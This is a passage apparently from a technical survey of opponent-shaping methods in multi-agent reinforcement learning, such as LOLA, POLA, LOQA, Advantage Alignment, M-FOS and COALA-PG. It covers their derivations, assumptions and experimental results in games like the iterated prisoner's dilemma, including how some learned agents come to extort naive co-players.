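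Correct predictions did not eliminate the arrogance. With η = 1, one consistent solution for the tandem game is f₁ = f₂ = (2 - s)/2. From the equilibrium at s = 1, each rider adds 1/2, and they stop at s = 2 with a joint payoff of -4. Each rider predicted the other's move exactly, yet both ended up worse off than at the equilibrium. Willi and colleagues proved more generally that for any η, no linear consistent update in this game preserves more than one of its stable fixed points. The consistency equations can also have several solutions, so consistency alone does not determine how two agents will learn, although in practice separate COLA runs found similar solutions.

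Consistency does not guarantee cooperation in the IPD either, since COLA was among the methods that defected at low assumed step sizes. At a step size of 1.0, COLA agents came close to the best joint payoff with a noisy policy that resembles tit-for-tat. LOLA, which is not consistent, learned a cleaner tit-for-tat at the same step size, while higher-order LOLA diverged and did badly.

The IPD experiment is a weak test of full consistency, however, because COLA only partly solved the equations. At a step size of 1.0, the remaining mismatch was about 1.06, which is higher than in most of the other games but far below fourth-order LOLA's 381.

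Willi and colleagues also showed that the step-by-step expansion of competitive gradient descent, a method from 2019, reproduces higher-order versions of Zhang and Lesser's update, which contain no shaping. The paper that introduced the method had claimed that the expansion reproduces higher-order LOLA, which would have given a consistent update from a single formula. In the IPD, competitive gradient descent ended in mutual defection even with a high look-ahead rate, which is further evidence that cooperation there comes from shaping.

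Consistency helps when steps are large. In a zero-sum game where one player receives xy and the other -xy, LOLA and SOS move ever further from the equilibrium at zero for any η above 1. The linear consistent update converges for every η, and does so faster as η grows. This result does not contradict the guarantee for SOS, which covers only small steps.

The size of the look-ahead step also mattered in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. At high look-ahead rates, COLA agents swerved, while SOS agents and agents with the usual LOLA formula crashed. LOLA agents also swerved when they used the exact gradient of the return after the co-player's step, instead of the usual first-order approximation, so the false assumption about the co-player can't fully explain the crashes.

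In a small ultimatum game, one player offers either to split $10 evenly or to keep $8 and give the other player $2. The other player can reject the uneven offer, which leaves both with nothing. COLA was the only method that reliably reached the even split at a high look-ahead rate, though at low rates every method reached the uneven split.

COLA's networks take every parameter of both policies as input. This is feasible when each policy has five parameters, but difficult when the policies are themselves neural networks. Willi and colleagues left larger policies and games with more than two players to future work.

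### When the same policy has different parameters

A LOLA update depends on how a program stores a policy as well as on what the policy does. In the previous section's example, the co-player cooperated with probability q and adjusted q directly. Suppose its program stores u = 2q instead. The gradient in u is half the gradient in q, and each change in u moves q by half as much, so a step of the same size η moves q only a quarter as far. The agent then learns to reciprocate only if η exceeds 0.4, up from 0.1, even though the game and the co-player's possible behaviours are the same.

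*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* shows the same effect in the full IPD. Its experiment used memory-one policies but parameterized them differently, so that in every situation except CD, the log-odds of cooperating were the parameter for that situation minus twice the parameter for CD. The agents could still represent every memory-one policy, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. The parameterization therefore affects which equilibrium the agents reach, not just how fast they reach it.

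The problem is hard to avoid with neural networks. On the same IPD, LOLA agents with neural-network policies often ended up defecting unconditionally. In another test, two networks with different weights but identical policies had very different probabilities of cooperating after a single LOLA update.

The paper's remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), penalises changes in behaviour rather than changes in parameters. The agent looks for new parameters θ₁′ that maximise

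J₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) - β₁ D(π₁, π₁′)

where π₁ and π₁′ are its old and new policies, D measures how far their action probabilities differ, and β₁ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent assumes that its co-player solves the same kind of problem in response, so that θ₂′ maximises

J₂(θ₁′, θ₂′) - β₂ D(π₂, π₂′)

For D, the experiments used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over situations.

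An ordinary gradient step solves a simplified version of this problem, with a linear approximation in place of the return and the squared distance between old and new parameters in place of the penalty D. LOLA is POLA with both simplifications, and its use of parameter distance makes it sensitive to how the parameters represent the policy. POLA's returns and penalties depend only on the policies' behaviour, so if each problem has a unique solution, two agents that behave the same way before an update also behave the same way after it, even if their parameters differ.

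Computing the exact solution is usually infeasible, so the paper uses two approximations. In outer POLA, the agent repeats gradient steps on its own penalised objective until convergence, but still predicts an ordinary gradient step for the co-player. That prediction still depends on the co-player's parameters. POLA-DiCE takes a fixed number of gradient steps on each player's penalised objective and estimates the derivatives from simulated episodes.

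The two networks with identical policies had much more similar policies after a POLA update than after a LOLA update. The practical versions of POLA also learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA in the IPD and in other settings with neural networks, including when the agents had to infer each other's policies from observed actions.

POLA is better suited than LOLA to a fitted model of the co-player. LOLA's gradient depends on how the designer parameterises the model, whereas exact POLA only requires the model to behave like the co-player. The agent still has to know the co-player's payoffs and assume that the co-player learns by a particular rule. POLA also takes more computation than LOLA, because the agent repeatedly solves the co-player's optimisation problem while solving its own.

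### Influence through action values

SOS, COLA and POLA all still predict a change in the co-player's parameters. To look several updates ahead, a program must compute those updates in sequence and store every calculation so that it can differentiate through them. For a large network, this takes a lot of time and memory. *LOQA* (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness; Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) removed the simulated updates.

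The method describes the co-player by its action values. The value Q₂(s, b) is the return that the co-player can expect if it makes move b in situation s. LOQA assumes that the co-player prefers moves with higher values, according to

π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′)

where the sum runs over all moves b′ that the co-player could make. The agent influences these values through its own later responses. If it defects more often after the co-player defects, for example, it lowers the co-player's value for defecting.

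A simple example is a co-player in the IPD whose own moves ignore the past, on the 1/-1/2/0 scale with γ = 0.96. Cooperating lowers its immediate payoff by 1. If the agent's degree of reciprocity is r, cooperating also raises the agent's probability of cooperating in the next round by r, which is worth 2γr to the co-player. Cooperating is therefore worth 2γr - 1 more than defecting. Under LOQA's formula, the co-player cooperates with probability 27% when r = 0, 49% when r = 0.5, and 72% when r = 1 (tit-for-tat). The agent can calculate how much more cooperation it would get by reciprocating, without simulating any learning.

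In an ordinary policy gradient the co-player's probabilities do not depend on θ₁. Under LOQA's assumption they do, which adds a second term:

E[ Σₜ A₁ₜ ∇₁( log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + log π̂₂(bₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Here A₁ₜ is the agent's advantage in round t, which is how much the two players' moves in that round raised the agent's expected return. The second term makes the agent more likely to respond in ways that raise the value of co-player moves for which A₁ₜ is positive. The program estimates Q₂ for the co-player's actual move from the rewards that followed it in the same episode, and differentiates this estimate with DiCE.

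The formula contains no co-player parameters, learning rule or step size η. However, LOQA has to estimate Q₂, so it needs the co-player's rewards, and in the experiments it also had access to the co-player's own action-value function. Aghajohari and colleagues note that an agent could use its own estimate instead. LOQA also makes the strong assumption that the co-player has already adapted fully to the new values, whereas LOLA predicts only one small learning step. How strongly the co-player is assumed to adapt depends on the payoff scale. Doubling every payoff in the example above lowers the probability of cooperating at r = 0 from 27% to 12%.

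Aghajohari and colleagues trained memory-one agents on the IPD for 4,500 iterations, which took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents learned policies similar to tit-for-tat, but they cooperated and retaliated with probabilities below one. One reason is that the exponential formula never gives any move a probability of exactly one. The more important reason in practice is that the training games came to consist almost entirely of mutual cooperation. This left few examples of how to respond to a defection, and the agents became less likely to retaliate. How easy an agent is to exploit can therefore depend on when training stops.

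In the grid game Coins, LOQA agents needed two hours of training, while POLA agents needed eight. LOQA agents trained against copies of themselves and against earlier versions of their policy. In Coins, both kinds of training partner made the agents more cooperative with each other and harder to exploit, so LOQA's results reflect its training partners as well as its gradient.

### Changing only the advantage

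Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's extra term to a small change in an ordinary policy gradient. They ignored the sum in the denominator of π̂₂ and introduced a number β for how strongly the co-player follows its action values. The extra term then contains the gradient of Q₂, which depends on everything the agent does in later rounds. Collecting all the terms that belong to one of the agent's moves gives a policy gradient with the modified advantage

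A\*ₜ = A₁ₜ + βγ ( Σ γ^(t-k) A₁ₖ ) A₂ₜ

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. The agent's present advantage is A₁ₜ, and the co-player's is A₂ₜ.

The sum includes earlier moves because rewarding a co-player now makes those moves more valuable to it. The agent benefits if the co-player places more value on moves that were good for the agent and less on moves that were bad for it. If two players each cooperate half of the time in a single round, on the 1/-1/2/0 scale, each expects a payoff of 0.5. The agent's advantage is 0.5 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only the co-player does, -1.5 if only the agent does and -0.5 if neither does. Its sign therefore depends only on the co-player's move.

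Suppose that βγ = 0.9 and that the agent makes a move that costs it 1 and gives the co-player 2. If its past advantages sum to +2, the modified advantage is

-1 + 0.9 · 2 · 2 = 2.6

so the agent becomes more likely to make such a move after a history like this. If they sum to -2, the modified advantage is

-1 + 0.9 · (-2) · 2 = -4.6

and the agent becomes less likely to make it, by much more than under an ordinary policy gradient. The signs reverse for a move that gains the agent 1 and costs the co-player 2:

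| Sum of the agent's past advantages | Costs the agent 1, gives the co-player 2 | Gains the agent 1, costs the co-player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2.6 | -2.6 |
| 0 | -1 | 1 |
| -2 | -4.6 | 4.6 |

The agent learns to be generous to a co-player that has treated it well and to punish one that has treated it badly. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the formula the same way and applies the method to language models.

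The first round has no history, so the added term is zero and does not directly encourage the agent to start by cooperating. The agent can learn to do so only through its ordinary advantage, once co-players have begun to return cooperation.

The weight β has much the same role as η in LOLA. Suppose γ = 0.9 and both players start out cooperating half of the time, whatever has happened before. After the co-player cooperates in the first round, the agent's discounted past advantage averages 0.9. Compared with defecting, cooperating in the second round lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2, so the modified advantage of cooperating minus that of defecting is 1.62β - 1. The agent learns to return cooperation only if β is above about 0.62.

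The method requires few changes to an existing training program. Duque and colleagues inserted the modified advantage into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. The program needs only first derivatives of the agent's own policy, and it doesn't simulate co-player updates or use DiCE. In their runs, they also replaced the discounted sum with a plain sum divided by the number of rounds so far, because this worked better.

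Duque and colleagues trained recurrent networks that received the whole history of a 16-round IPD with γ = 0.9. Averaged over ten random seeds, the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were close to tit-for-tat. This is a stronger test than LOQA's, which found similar behaviour in memory-one policies, because the network had to learn which parts of a longer history to respond to. Later attempts to reproduce LOQA and Advantage Alignment have included failures (see the section on checking claims of cooperation).

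Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA's extra term has the same form, but gives less weight to past moves the co-player was already nearly certain to make. Under a restrictive assumption about the co-player's parameters, LOLA's shaping term also reduces to products of the two players' advantages. The methods therefore share a mechanism, though they make different assumptions about how the co-player responds.

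Advantage Alignment also claims a form of stability without SOS's factor p. At a Nash equilibrium, every move a player makes has the same value for that player, and so an advantage of zero. The proof concludes that the added term vanishes. This argument holds when both players' moves are certain, but it is weaker when players mix between moves, because a player's advantage is then zero only on average over the other player's moves, while the formula multiplies the advantages for the actual pair of moves. As with SOS, the result applies to mutual defection as much as to cooperation.

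*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two players that sums the term over all co-players. The term multiplies each co-player's present advantage by the same sum of the agent's past advantages, regardless of which co-player caused them. It therefore gives the same weight to a generous co-player as to one that exploited the agent, and so rewards or punishes the group as a whole. Whether the agent learns to single out the exploiter depends on other parts of its training.

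### Which fault matters in which setting

When one developer trains both agents in the IPD with memory-one policies and exact gradients, these faults make little difference. LOLA with a large enough η cooperates about as well as SOS, and more cleanly than COLA. Stability matters more in games like the tandem game, where players choose amounts and can overshoot an equilibrium by pushing against each other. If a task needs a high look-ahead rate, the developer also has to check that learning converges at that rate, because SOS's guarantee may not cover it. A consistent update may converge where SOS does not.

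The choice of parameters becomes a serious concern when policies are neural networks or the agent has to fit a model of its co-player. If an update learns tit-for-tat with a table of five probabilities, that is weak evidence that it will produce cooperation in these settings. POLA addresses this problem directly. LOQA and Advantage Alignment don't use the co-player's parameters, so they avoid the part of the problem that comes from them. These two methods also become more attractive as networks grow, because simulating updates then takes more compute.

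What an agent must know about its co-player matters most when different parties build the two:

| Method | What it needs to know about the co-player's policy | Assumed response of the co-player | Needs the co-player's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its parameters or a fitted model | One naive gradient step | Yes |
| SOS | Its parameters and gradients | One naive gradient step | Yes |
| COLA | Its parameters | A shaping update consistent with the agent's own | Yes |
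| POLA | Its behaviour, which a fitted model can supply | An update with a penalty on changes in behaviour | Yes |
| LOQA | Its moves | Prefers moves with higher action values | Yes |
| Advantage Alignment | Its moves | Prefers moves with higher action values | Yes |

All of these methods still need the co-player's rewards. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a negotiation game where each player normally knows only its own valuation of the goods. They made the valuations public because Advantage Alignment uses the co-player's value function, which would otherwise have given it an unfair advantage over ordinary PPO agents. An agent negotiating with another company's system would have to estimate that system's valuations, and a wrong estimate could lead it to reward moves that the other side doesn't value. It would also gain nothing from trying to shape a system whose policy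 stays fixed, since all six methods assume that the co-player responds to incentives.

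## Treating the co-player's learning as part of the environment

The six methods compared so far build an assumption about the co-player's response into the agent's gradient. An agent can also discover that response by trial and error, using an existing kind of learning algorithm, if training episodes are extended so that it plays the same co-player for long enough to observe the co-player learning.

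### Many plays in one long episode

A meta-episode consists of M inner episodes, each a complete play of the game. The co-player updates its policy after every inner episode, while the agent changes its weights only after the whole meta-episode. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over the meta-episode. Each new meta-episode starts with a fresh co-player.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, describe this as a game with a single player, the meta-game:

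- The state is the pair of policies that the two players currently have.
- The agent's action is to choose its policy for the next inner episode.
- The reward is the agent's return in that inner episode.
- The co-player's learning rule determines the next state, because it turns the co-player's old policy into a new one.

If every co-player learns by the same rule, this environment is stationary. The co-player still changes, but the agent can learn to predict and influence those changes. Any gain from shaping the co-player's learning also comes within the meta-episode, so ordinary return maximisation rewards shaping.

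The example from the section on LOLA shows the effect. The co-player there cooperates with probability q, which starts at 0.5, and the agent has a degree of reciprocity r. Suppose that the co-player's step size η is 0.2 and that the agent keeps r fixed for the whole meta-episode. Its payoffs on the 1/-1/2/0 scale are then:

| Reciprocity | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
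| r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | -0.3 | 0.3 |
| r = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.146 | -0.158 | 0.438 |

The agent does slightly better without reciprocity over the first two episodes (0.6 against 0.596), but better with it over all three. A learner that compares the three-episode totals will become more reciprocal, even without information about the co-player's payoffs, parameters or learning rule.

Longer meta-episodes also let the agent shape slower learners. In this example, the total rises with r at the start if η exceeds 0.2/(M - 1). This threshold is 0.2 for two inner episodes, 0.1 for three and just over 0.01 for twenty. LOLA accounts only for the effect of the next update, so it would not become reciprocal here with such small steps.

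### A policy that chooses policies

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), closely follows the definition of the meta-game. In the IPD, the agent's meta-policy is a small neural network that takes both players' memory-one policies as input and outputs the agent's five probabilities for the next inner episode. The co-player's next update depends only on those two policies, so the network's input includes everything that matters for the future.

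Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy both with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to the best networks found so far. They reported the better of the two results for each co-player. Each meta-episode had 100 inner episodes, and they computed each inner episode's return from the exact formula.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged -0.51 per round and the naive learner averaged -2.14. Each player gets -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets -3. M-FOS therefore scored well above what mutual cooperation would have given it. In the same set-up, LOLA averaged -1.30 and its naive co-player -1.52. M-FOS did better than LOLA even though LOLA is given the naive learner's exact update rule and M-FOS has to learn it.

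The naive learner's -2.14 is surprisingly low, since always defecting guarantees at least -2. The kind of extorter Press and Dyson described can't push a co-player below that level if the co-player replies optimally. M-FOS pushed the naive learner below it by changing its own policy during the meta-episode. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. A naive learner takes only one gradient step after each inner episode, so it was always adapting to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

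To confirm this explanation, Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and computes a near-optimal reply to it with a thousand gradient steps. M-FOS cannot surprise such a co-player by switching policies. It settled on a policy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and still averaged -0.71.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, averaging -0.73 to LOLA's -2.09, but with PPO the two ended at about mutual cooperation (-1.03 and -1.02). Foerster and colleagues had left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

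LOLA initially beat M-FOS in Chicken, scoring 0.87 to -0.94. M-FOS started each meta-episode with a random policy by default, and LOLA was driving straight after a single update, which left M-FOS to swerve. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well, M-FOS scored 0.5 and LOLA scored -1.5. The first inner episode can therefore determine which agent shapes the other.

Like COLA's networks, a meta-policy that reads and writes complete policies is impractical when those policies are neural networks. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) therefore distinguishes two versions of M-FOS. One observes all the policy parameters, and the other observes past play, which works if past play represents the policies well enough. In the second version, a recurrent network (a network with an internal memory) reads the games from the last inner episode and outputs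 a list of numbers. A separate network, which plays the game, takes these numbers as an extra input to guide its behavior in the next episode.

Two related methods simplify or replace the meta-policy. The Good Shepherd (Balaguer et al., 2022) keeps one policy fixed for the whole meta-episode and looks for the policy that earns the most while the co-player learns, as in the table above. Meta-Value Learning (Cooijmans et al., 2023) learns to estimate the long-run value of each pair of policies and moves the agent's parameters along the gradient of that estimate.

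### One memory for the whole meta-episode

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, argued that M-FOS doesn't need two networks. Their method, Shaper, uses a single recurrent network that plays the game and keeps its memory across inner episodes, clearing it only when the meta-episode ends. The weights stay fixed during a meta-episode, so any change in Shaper's behaviour in that time comes from its memory.

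Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory. History is what has happened in the current inner episode, and an agent needs it to reciprocate. Context is what happened in earlier inner episodes, which shows how the co-player is learning. The Good Shepherd has at most one round of history and no context.

Matching pennies shows why a fixed policy without memory may not be enough. In this zero-sum game, one player wins 1 if the two coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ. A co-player can learn to beat any fixed policy except a random one, so a memoryless agent can do no better against a learner than play randomly and average zero. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the Good Shepherd did this, while Shaper averaged 0.9 per round because it kept changing its play as the co-player adapted.

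Shaper's training uses evolution strategies. The program makes many copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and plays whole meta-episodes with every copy. It then moves the original weights towards those of the copies that earned the most. The method needs no gradient of the policy and no information about which action led to which reward, but it requires many rounds of play. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to larger groups, using 100 copies and meta-episodes of 1,000 inner episodes with 100 rounds each. Each weight update therefore took at least ten million rounds.

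Khan and colleagues compared the methods on an IPD of finite length, where agents have to learn from sampled play. The naive learner used PPO to update a table of probabilities. The table below sets their results beside those of Lu and colleagues, converted to the 1/-1/2/0 scale so that the joint payoff of full cooperation is 2 and that of mutual defection is 0:

| Experiment | Agent | Agent's average | Naive learner's average | Joint payoff |
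|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, exact returns | LOLA | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| Lu and colleagues, exact returns | M-FOS | 1.49 | -0.14 | 1.35 |
| Khan and colleagues, sampled play | Good Shepherd | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Khan and colleagues, sampled play | M-FOS | 1.4 | -0.3 | 1.1 |
| Khan and colleagues, sampled play | Shaper | 1.9 | -0.8 | 1.1 |

Only rows from the same experiment are comparable, because the games and the naive learners differ between experiments. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, Shaper scored close to the maximum of 2, which an agent gets when it always defects and its co-player always cooperates. The Good Shepherd was the weakest of the three at exploiting its co-player but produced the best joint outcome, so an agent that shapes more effectively is not necessarily more cooperative. All three pairs did better jointly than two naive learners, which averaged 0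 each.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether Shaper uses context. They had a naive learner in the IPD stop learning after two inner episodes, at which point shaping it becomes pointless. Shaper then changed its play, defecting against co-players whether they had frozen in cooperation or in defection. It averaged -0.8 on the -1/-3/0/-2 scale, compared with -1.25 for a version whose memory was cleared between inner episodes. In matching pennies with 100 rounds per inner episode, however, the version without memory did as well as the full one, probably because 100 rounds are enough to infer the co-player's current policy without earlier context. With two rounds per inner episode, the version without memory averaged zero, while the full version averaged 0.5.

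### Why the co-player's batch matters

A policy gradient could make training more efficient than evolution strategies do, because it gives each action its own credit instead of scoring only whole meta-episodes. But the way the co-player learns makes this credit hard to assign. A single game is too noisy a basis for an update, so reinforcement learners usually play a batch of B games in parallel and update once from all of them. If the agent cooperates in game 1, that affects the co-player's update, and the updated co-player then plays in all B games. Part of the reward for cooperating in game 1 therefore arrives in games 2 to B, and an ordinary policy gradient doesn't credit that reward to the action.

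Meulemans and colleagues (ICLR 2025) solved this with COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). They treat the whole batch as one environment, whose hidden state contains the situations in all B games and the co-player's parameters. In every round the agent takes one action in each game, and its objective is its total reward over the meta-episode, averaged over the B games.

The agent uses the same network for every game, and the network receives only that game's history since the first inner episode. A network that received the whole batch could track the co-player's learning more closely, but the agent could not then use it in a single game against another learning-aware agent.

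Let each inner episode have T rounds, and number the rounds of the meta-episode from 1 to MT. For an action aᵢₜ in game i and round t, write hᵢₜ for everything the agent has observed in that game so far. Let Nᵢₜ be the sum of the agent's rewards in game i from round t to the end of the current inner episode. Let Lⱼₜ be the sum of its rewards in game j over all later inner episodes. Meulemans and colleagues' theorem states that the gradient of the objective is

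E[ Σᵢ Σₜ ∇₁ log π₁(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) · (Nᵢₜ + Σⱼ Lⱼₜ) / B ]

where i and j run over all B games. The proof has two main steps.

The first step is to apply the ordinary policy gradient to the whole batch. Each combined action gets credit for all the reward that follows it, averaged over the B games. Because the agent acts in each game separately, the log-probability of a combined action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its B parts. Each part aᵢₜ therefore gets the same weight, the sum of rewards across all games from round t onwards, divided by B.

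The next step removes the rewards that an action cannot have influenced. The co-player does not update until the current inner episode ends, so until then an action in game i has no effect on the rewards in the other games. Multiplying ∇₁ log π₁ by a quantity that doesn't depend on the action gives zero on average, because the action probabilities sum to 1. Removing these rewards from the formula therefore doesn't change the expected gradient. This leaves Nᵢₜ from the action's own game and the rewards from every game in later inner episodes.

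The gradient estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average over sampled play. The formula contains no second derivatives. It also doesn't include the co-player's parameters, rewards or learning rule, because these affect the result only through the rewards the agent collects.

### How it differs from an ordinary policy gradient

A developer who overlooked the problem would apply a policy gradient to each game separately and average the results over the batch. The weight of each action would then be (Nᵢₜ + Lᵢₜ)/B. Meulemans and colleagues point out three differences between this and COALA-PG:

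- COALA-PG replaces the later rewards of the action's own game with the average over the whole batch, since the co-player's update affects every game.
- It adds up the gradient terms from the B games instead of averaging them. When a co-player learns from many games, one action has only a small influence on its update, roughly in proportion to 1/B, and the sum over B games makes up for this.
- It multiplies the reward of the current inner episode by 1/B, so that this reward doesn't outweigh the small effects on later episodes.

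Together, the three changes alter only the weight of each action, replacing Lᵢₜ with Σⱼ Lⱼₜ. The immediate reward keeps its weight, but an action now gets credit for later rewards in all B games instead of only its own.

Take a batch of two games and two inner episodes of one round each. The agent receives -1 and then 2 in game 1, and 0 and then 1 in game 2. Its first action in game 1 gets the weight

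0.5 · (-1) + 0.5 · (2 + 1) = 1.0

If the agent ignored game 2, the weight would be 0.5 · (-1 + 2) = 0.5. The first action in game 2 gets 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · (2 + 1) = 1.5, compared with 0.5 if the agent ignored game 1. No rewards follow the last inner episode, so both methods give the same weights there, 1.0 in game 1 and 0.5 in game 2.

These weights don't show that the first action in game 1 caused the later rewards. It may have had no effect on the reward of 1 in game 2. Over many meta-episodes, rewards that an action did not affect follow each possible action equally often, so they cancel out. Until then they add noise, which a baseline can reduce, as with DiCE. Meulemans and colleagues found it impractical to learn a baseline for the quantity in their formula directly, because that quantity hardly depends on the current episode when B is large. Instead, they trained the network to predict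 the ordinary return of a single game and rescaled its predictions.

The formula applies to games against naive learners. When the co-player is another learning-aware agent, it does not update during the meta-episode, so one game has no effect on the others. In this case, Meulemans and colleagues use the ordinary per-game gradient.

### The bias in M-FOS's gradient

M-FOS has a policy-gradient version too, which Lu and colleagues used for larger games. Their paper doesn't specify how it handles the co-player's batch, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the published code. It gives each action the weight

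Nᵢₜ + (Σⱼ Lⱼₜ) / B

This averages later rewards over the batch, as COALA-PG does, but leaves out the factor 1/B on the current episode. Current rewards therefore count B times too much relative to later ones. (One sentence in Meulemans and colleagues' paper suggests the opposite direction, but the formulas and the rest of the paper agree on this one.)

The error can change what the agent learns. Suppose that B is 16, and that cooperating once in one game costs the agent 1 immediately. Suppose also that it influences the co-player's update enough to raise the agent's later rewards by 0.25 in each of the 16 games. The agent gains 4 in total and loses 1, so it should cooperate more. On average, the action contributes the following to its own weight:

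| Gradient | Immediate cost | Later gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | -1/16 | 4/16 | 3/16 |
| M-FOS | -1 | 4/16 | -3/4 |
| Per game | -1/16 | 0.25/16 | -3/64 |

Only COALA-PG makes the agent more cooperative here. With M-FOS's weights, the agent would learn to cooperate only if cooperation yielded more than 16 in later rewards. As the co-player's batch grows, this threshold rises and M-FOS behaves more like a naive learner.

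The M-FOS sum in this example is 16 times the per-game sum. Averaging later rewards over the batch makes M-FOS's gradient less noisy, but it leaves the same imbalance between present and future. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, which would explain why Meulemans and colleagues found the two methods performed identically in the IPD. They also measured how much the current episode and later episodes each contributed to the gradient during training. Under COALA-PG the two contributions were balanced, while under the other two methods the contribution from later episodes almost disappeared.

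The bias does not affect M-FOS's scores in Lu and colleagues' IPD experiments, because the co-players there followed exact gradients instead of learning from batches of sampled games.

### LOLA as a special case

COALA-PG has no shaping term, but Meulemans and colleagues proved that its gradient contains LOLA's if the agent remembers only the current inner episode and its co-player is a naive learner that starts each meta-episode with the other agent's current parameters, θ₂.

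The case of two inner episodes is enough to see why. Let x be all the games that the players play in the first inner episode, and Δθ₂(x) the step that the co-player takes after them. The agent's objective is

J₁(θ₁, θ₂) + E[ J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(x)) ]

The agent's parameters affect the expectation in two ways. They determine how the agent plays in the second inner episode, and they influence which games x the co-player learns from. Differentiating with respect to the second influence gives

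E[ ∇₁ log P(x) · J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(x)) ]

where P(x) is the probability of those games. Its gradient, ∇₁ log P(x), is the sum of ∇₁ log π₁ over all the agent's actions in the first inner episode, in every game of the batch. This expression is thus the part of COALA-PG that credits early actions with later rewards.

For a small step, J₁ after the update is approximately J₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂(x) · ∇₂J₁. The constant J₁(θ₁, θ₂) averages out. If the co-player follows its policy gradient with step size η, its average step is η ∇₂J₂, and what remains is

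η (∇₁∇₂J₂) ∇₂J₁

which is LOLA's shaping term. The agent's actions in the second inner episode contribute the naive gradient and the anticipation term, because they face a co-player that has already updated. COALA-PG thereby estimates all three terms of the LOLA gradient from first derivatives alone. LOLA has to calculate how the agent's policy changes the co-player's step, whereas COALA-PG lets the co-player take the step and observes what follows.

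COALA-PG still differs from LOLA in two ways. The DiCE version of LOLA counts only the return after the last simulated update, while COALA-PG counts the return in every inner episode. In the example above, COALA-PG therefore also includes the naive gradient of the first inner episode. LOLA also assumes that the co-player takes one exact gradient step. A real learner's step depends on the games it happened to play, and COALA-PG accounts for this randomness.

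Meulemans and colleagues note that differentiating through the co-player's update can give the agent more detailed information if its model of the co-player is accurate. When the model is inaccurate, that detail can do harm, and learning from observed rewards is safer.

### What COALA-PG agents did to naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues first optimised the meta-game objective with exact gradients, for agents with memory-one policies facing naive learners. The agents learned to extort. Even those that started out defecting unconditionally left mutual defection, because an agent benefits from rewarding a naive learner for cooperating. Over 64 runs, the learned policies closely fitted Press and Dyson's formula for extortion, while random policies didn't. The experiment shows which policies the objective favours, but it doesn't test whether COALA-PG can reach them from sampled play.

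To test that, Meulemans and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing COALA-PG with M-FOS's gradient and the per-game gradient. The agent's policy was a Hawk network, a recurrent network whose computation grows linearly with the length of the history. The naive learners had the same type of network but saw only the current inner episode, and they updated from batches of 16 games. Each inner episode had 10 rounds, and each meta-episode had 20 inner episodes. All three methods used the same network, and a search over training settings gave the same settings for each, so differences in the results come from the gradients. The final comparison used five fresh random seeds.

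The COALA-PG agents earned considerably more reward than the others. Within a meta-episode, they rarely defected at the start, while the naive learner was becoming cooperative, and defected more and more towards the end. M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned less, as one would expect from a gradient that overweights immediate reward. Agents with the per-game gradient also defected from the start and earned less.

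The late defection follows from the objective. In the last inner episode, Lⱼₜ is zero, so the gradient depends only on immediate payoff, as it does for a naive learner. The meta-episode always had the same length, and a network that remembers all of it can learn to recognize when the end is near. Two far-sighted players would not cooperate at all if they knew when the game ended, but a naive learner doesn't reason ahead, so the agent can still get it to cooperate and then exploit it. Someone who saw only the first few inner episodes might well conclude that the agent was cooperative.

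High returns against naive learners are therefore evidence of successful shaping, not of cooperation. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other when training also included naive learners, as the section on training partners explains. They also shaped naive learners in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game covered in the section on grid worlds. The section on checking claims of cooperation discusses a 2026 reconstruction of the method.

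The agents in this experiment also needed a lot of practice for a game with two possible moves. In each of 3,000 training iterations, the agent played 16 games of 200 rounds with each of 128 co-players. That makes 384,000 complete meta-episodes, or about 1.2 billion rounds.

### What an agent must know about its co-player

The methods in this section don't need the co-player's rewards, unlike LOLA and its successors (Meta-Value Learning is a possible exception). But they need co-players that learn during the agent's training and start afresh for each meta-episode. A developer can easily simulate such learners but can't restart another company's system thousands of times, so the agent has to train against substitutes and may fail to shape a system that learns differently from them. The experiment above provides no evidence about unfamiliar learners, because every naive learner used the same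 algorithm and type of network and started from one of ten fixed sets of parameters.

COALA-PG also requires knowing when the co-player updates and which games it learns from. Without this information, a program can't separate current rewards from later ones or determine which games' rewards to add up. Shaper doesn't need it because its evolution strategies compare only the total rewards of whole meta-episodes.

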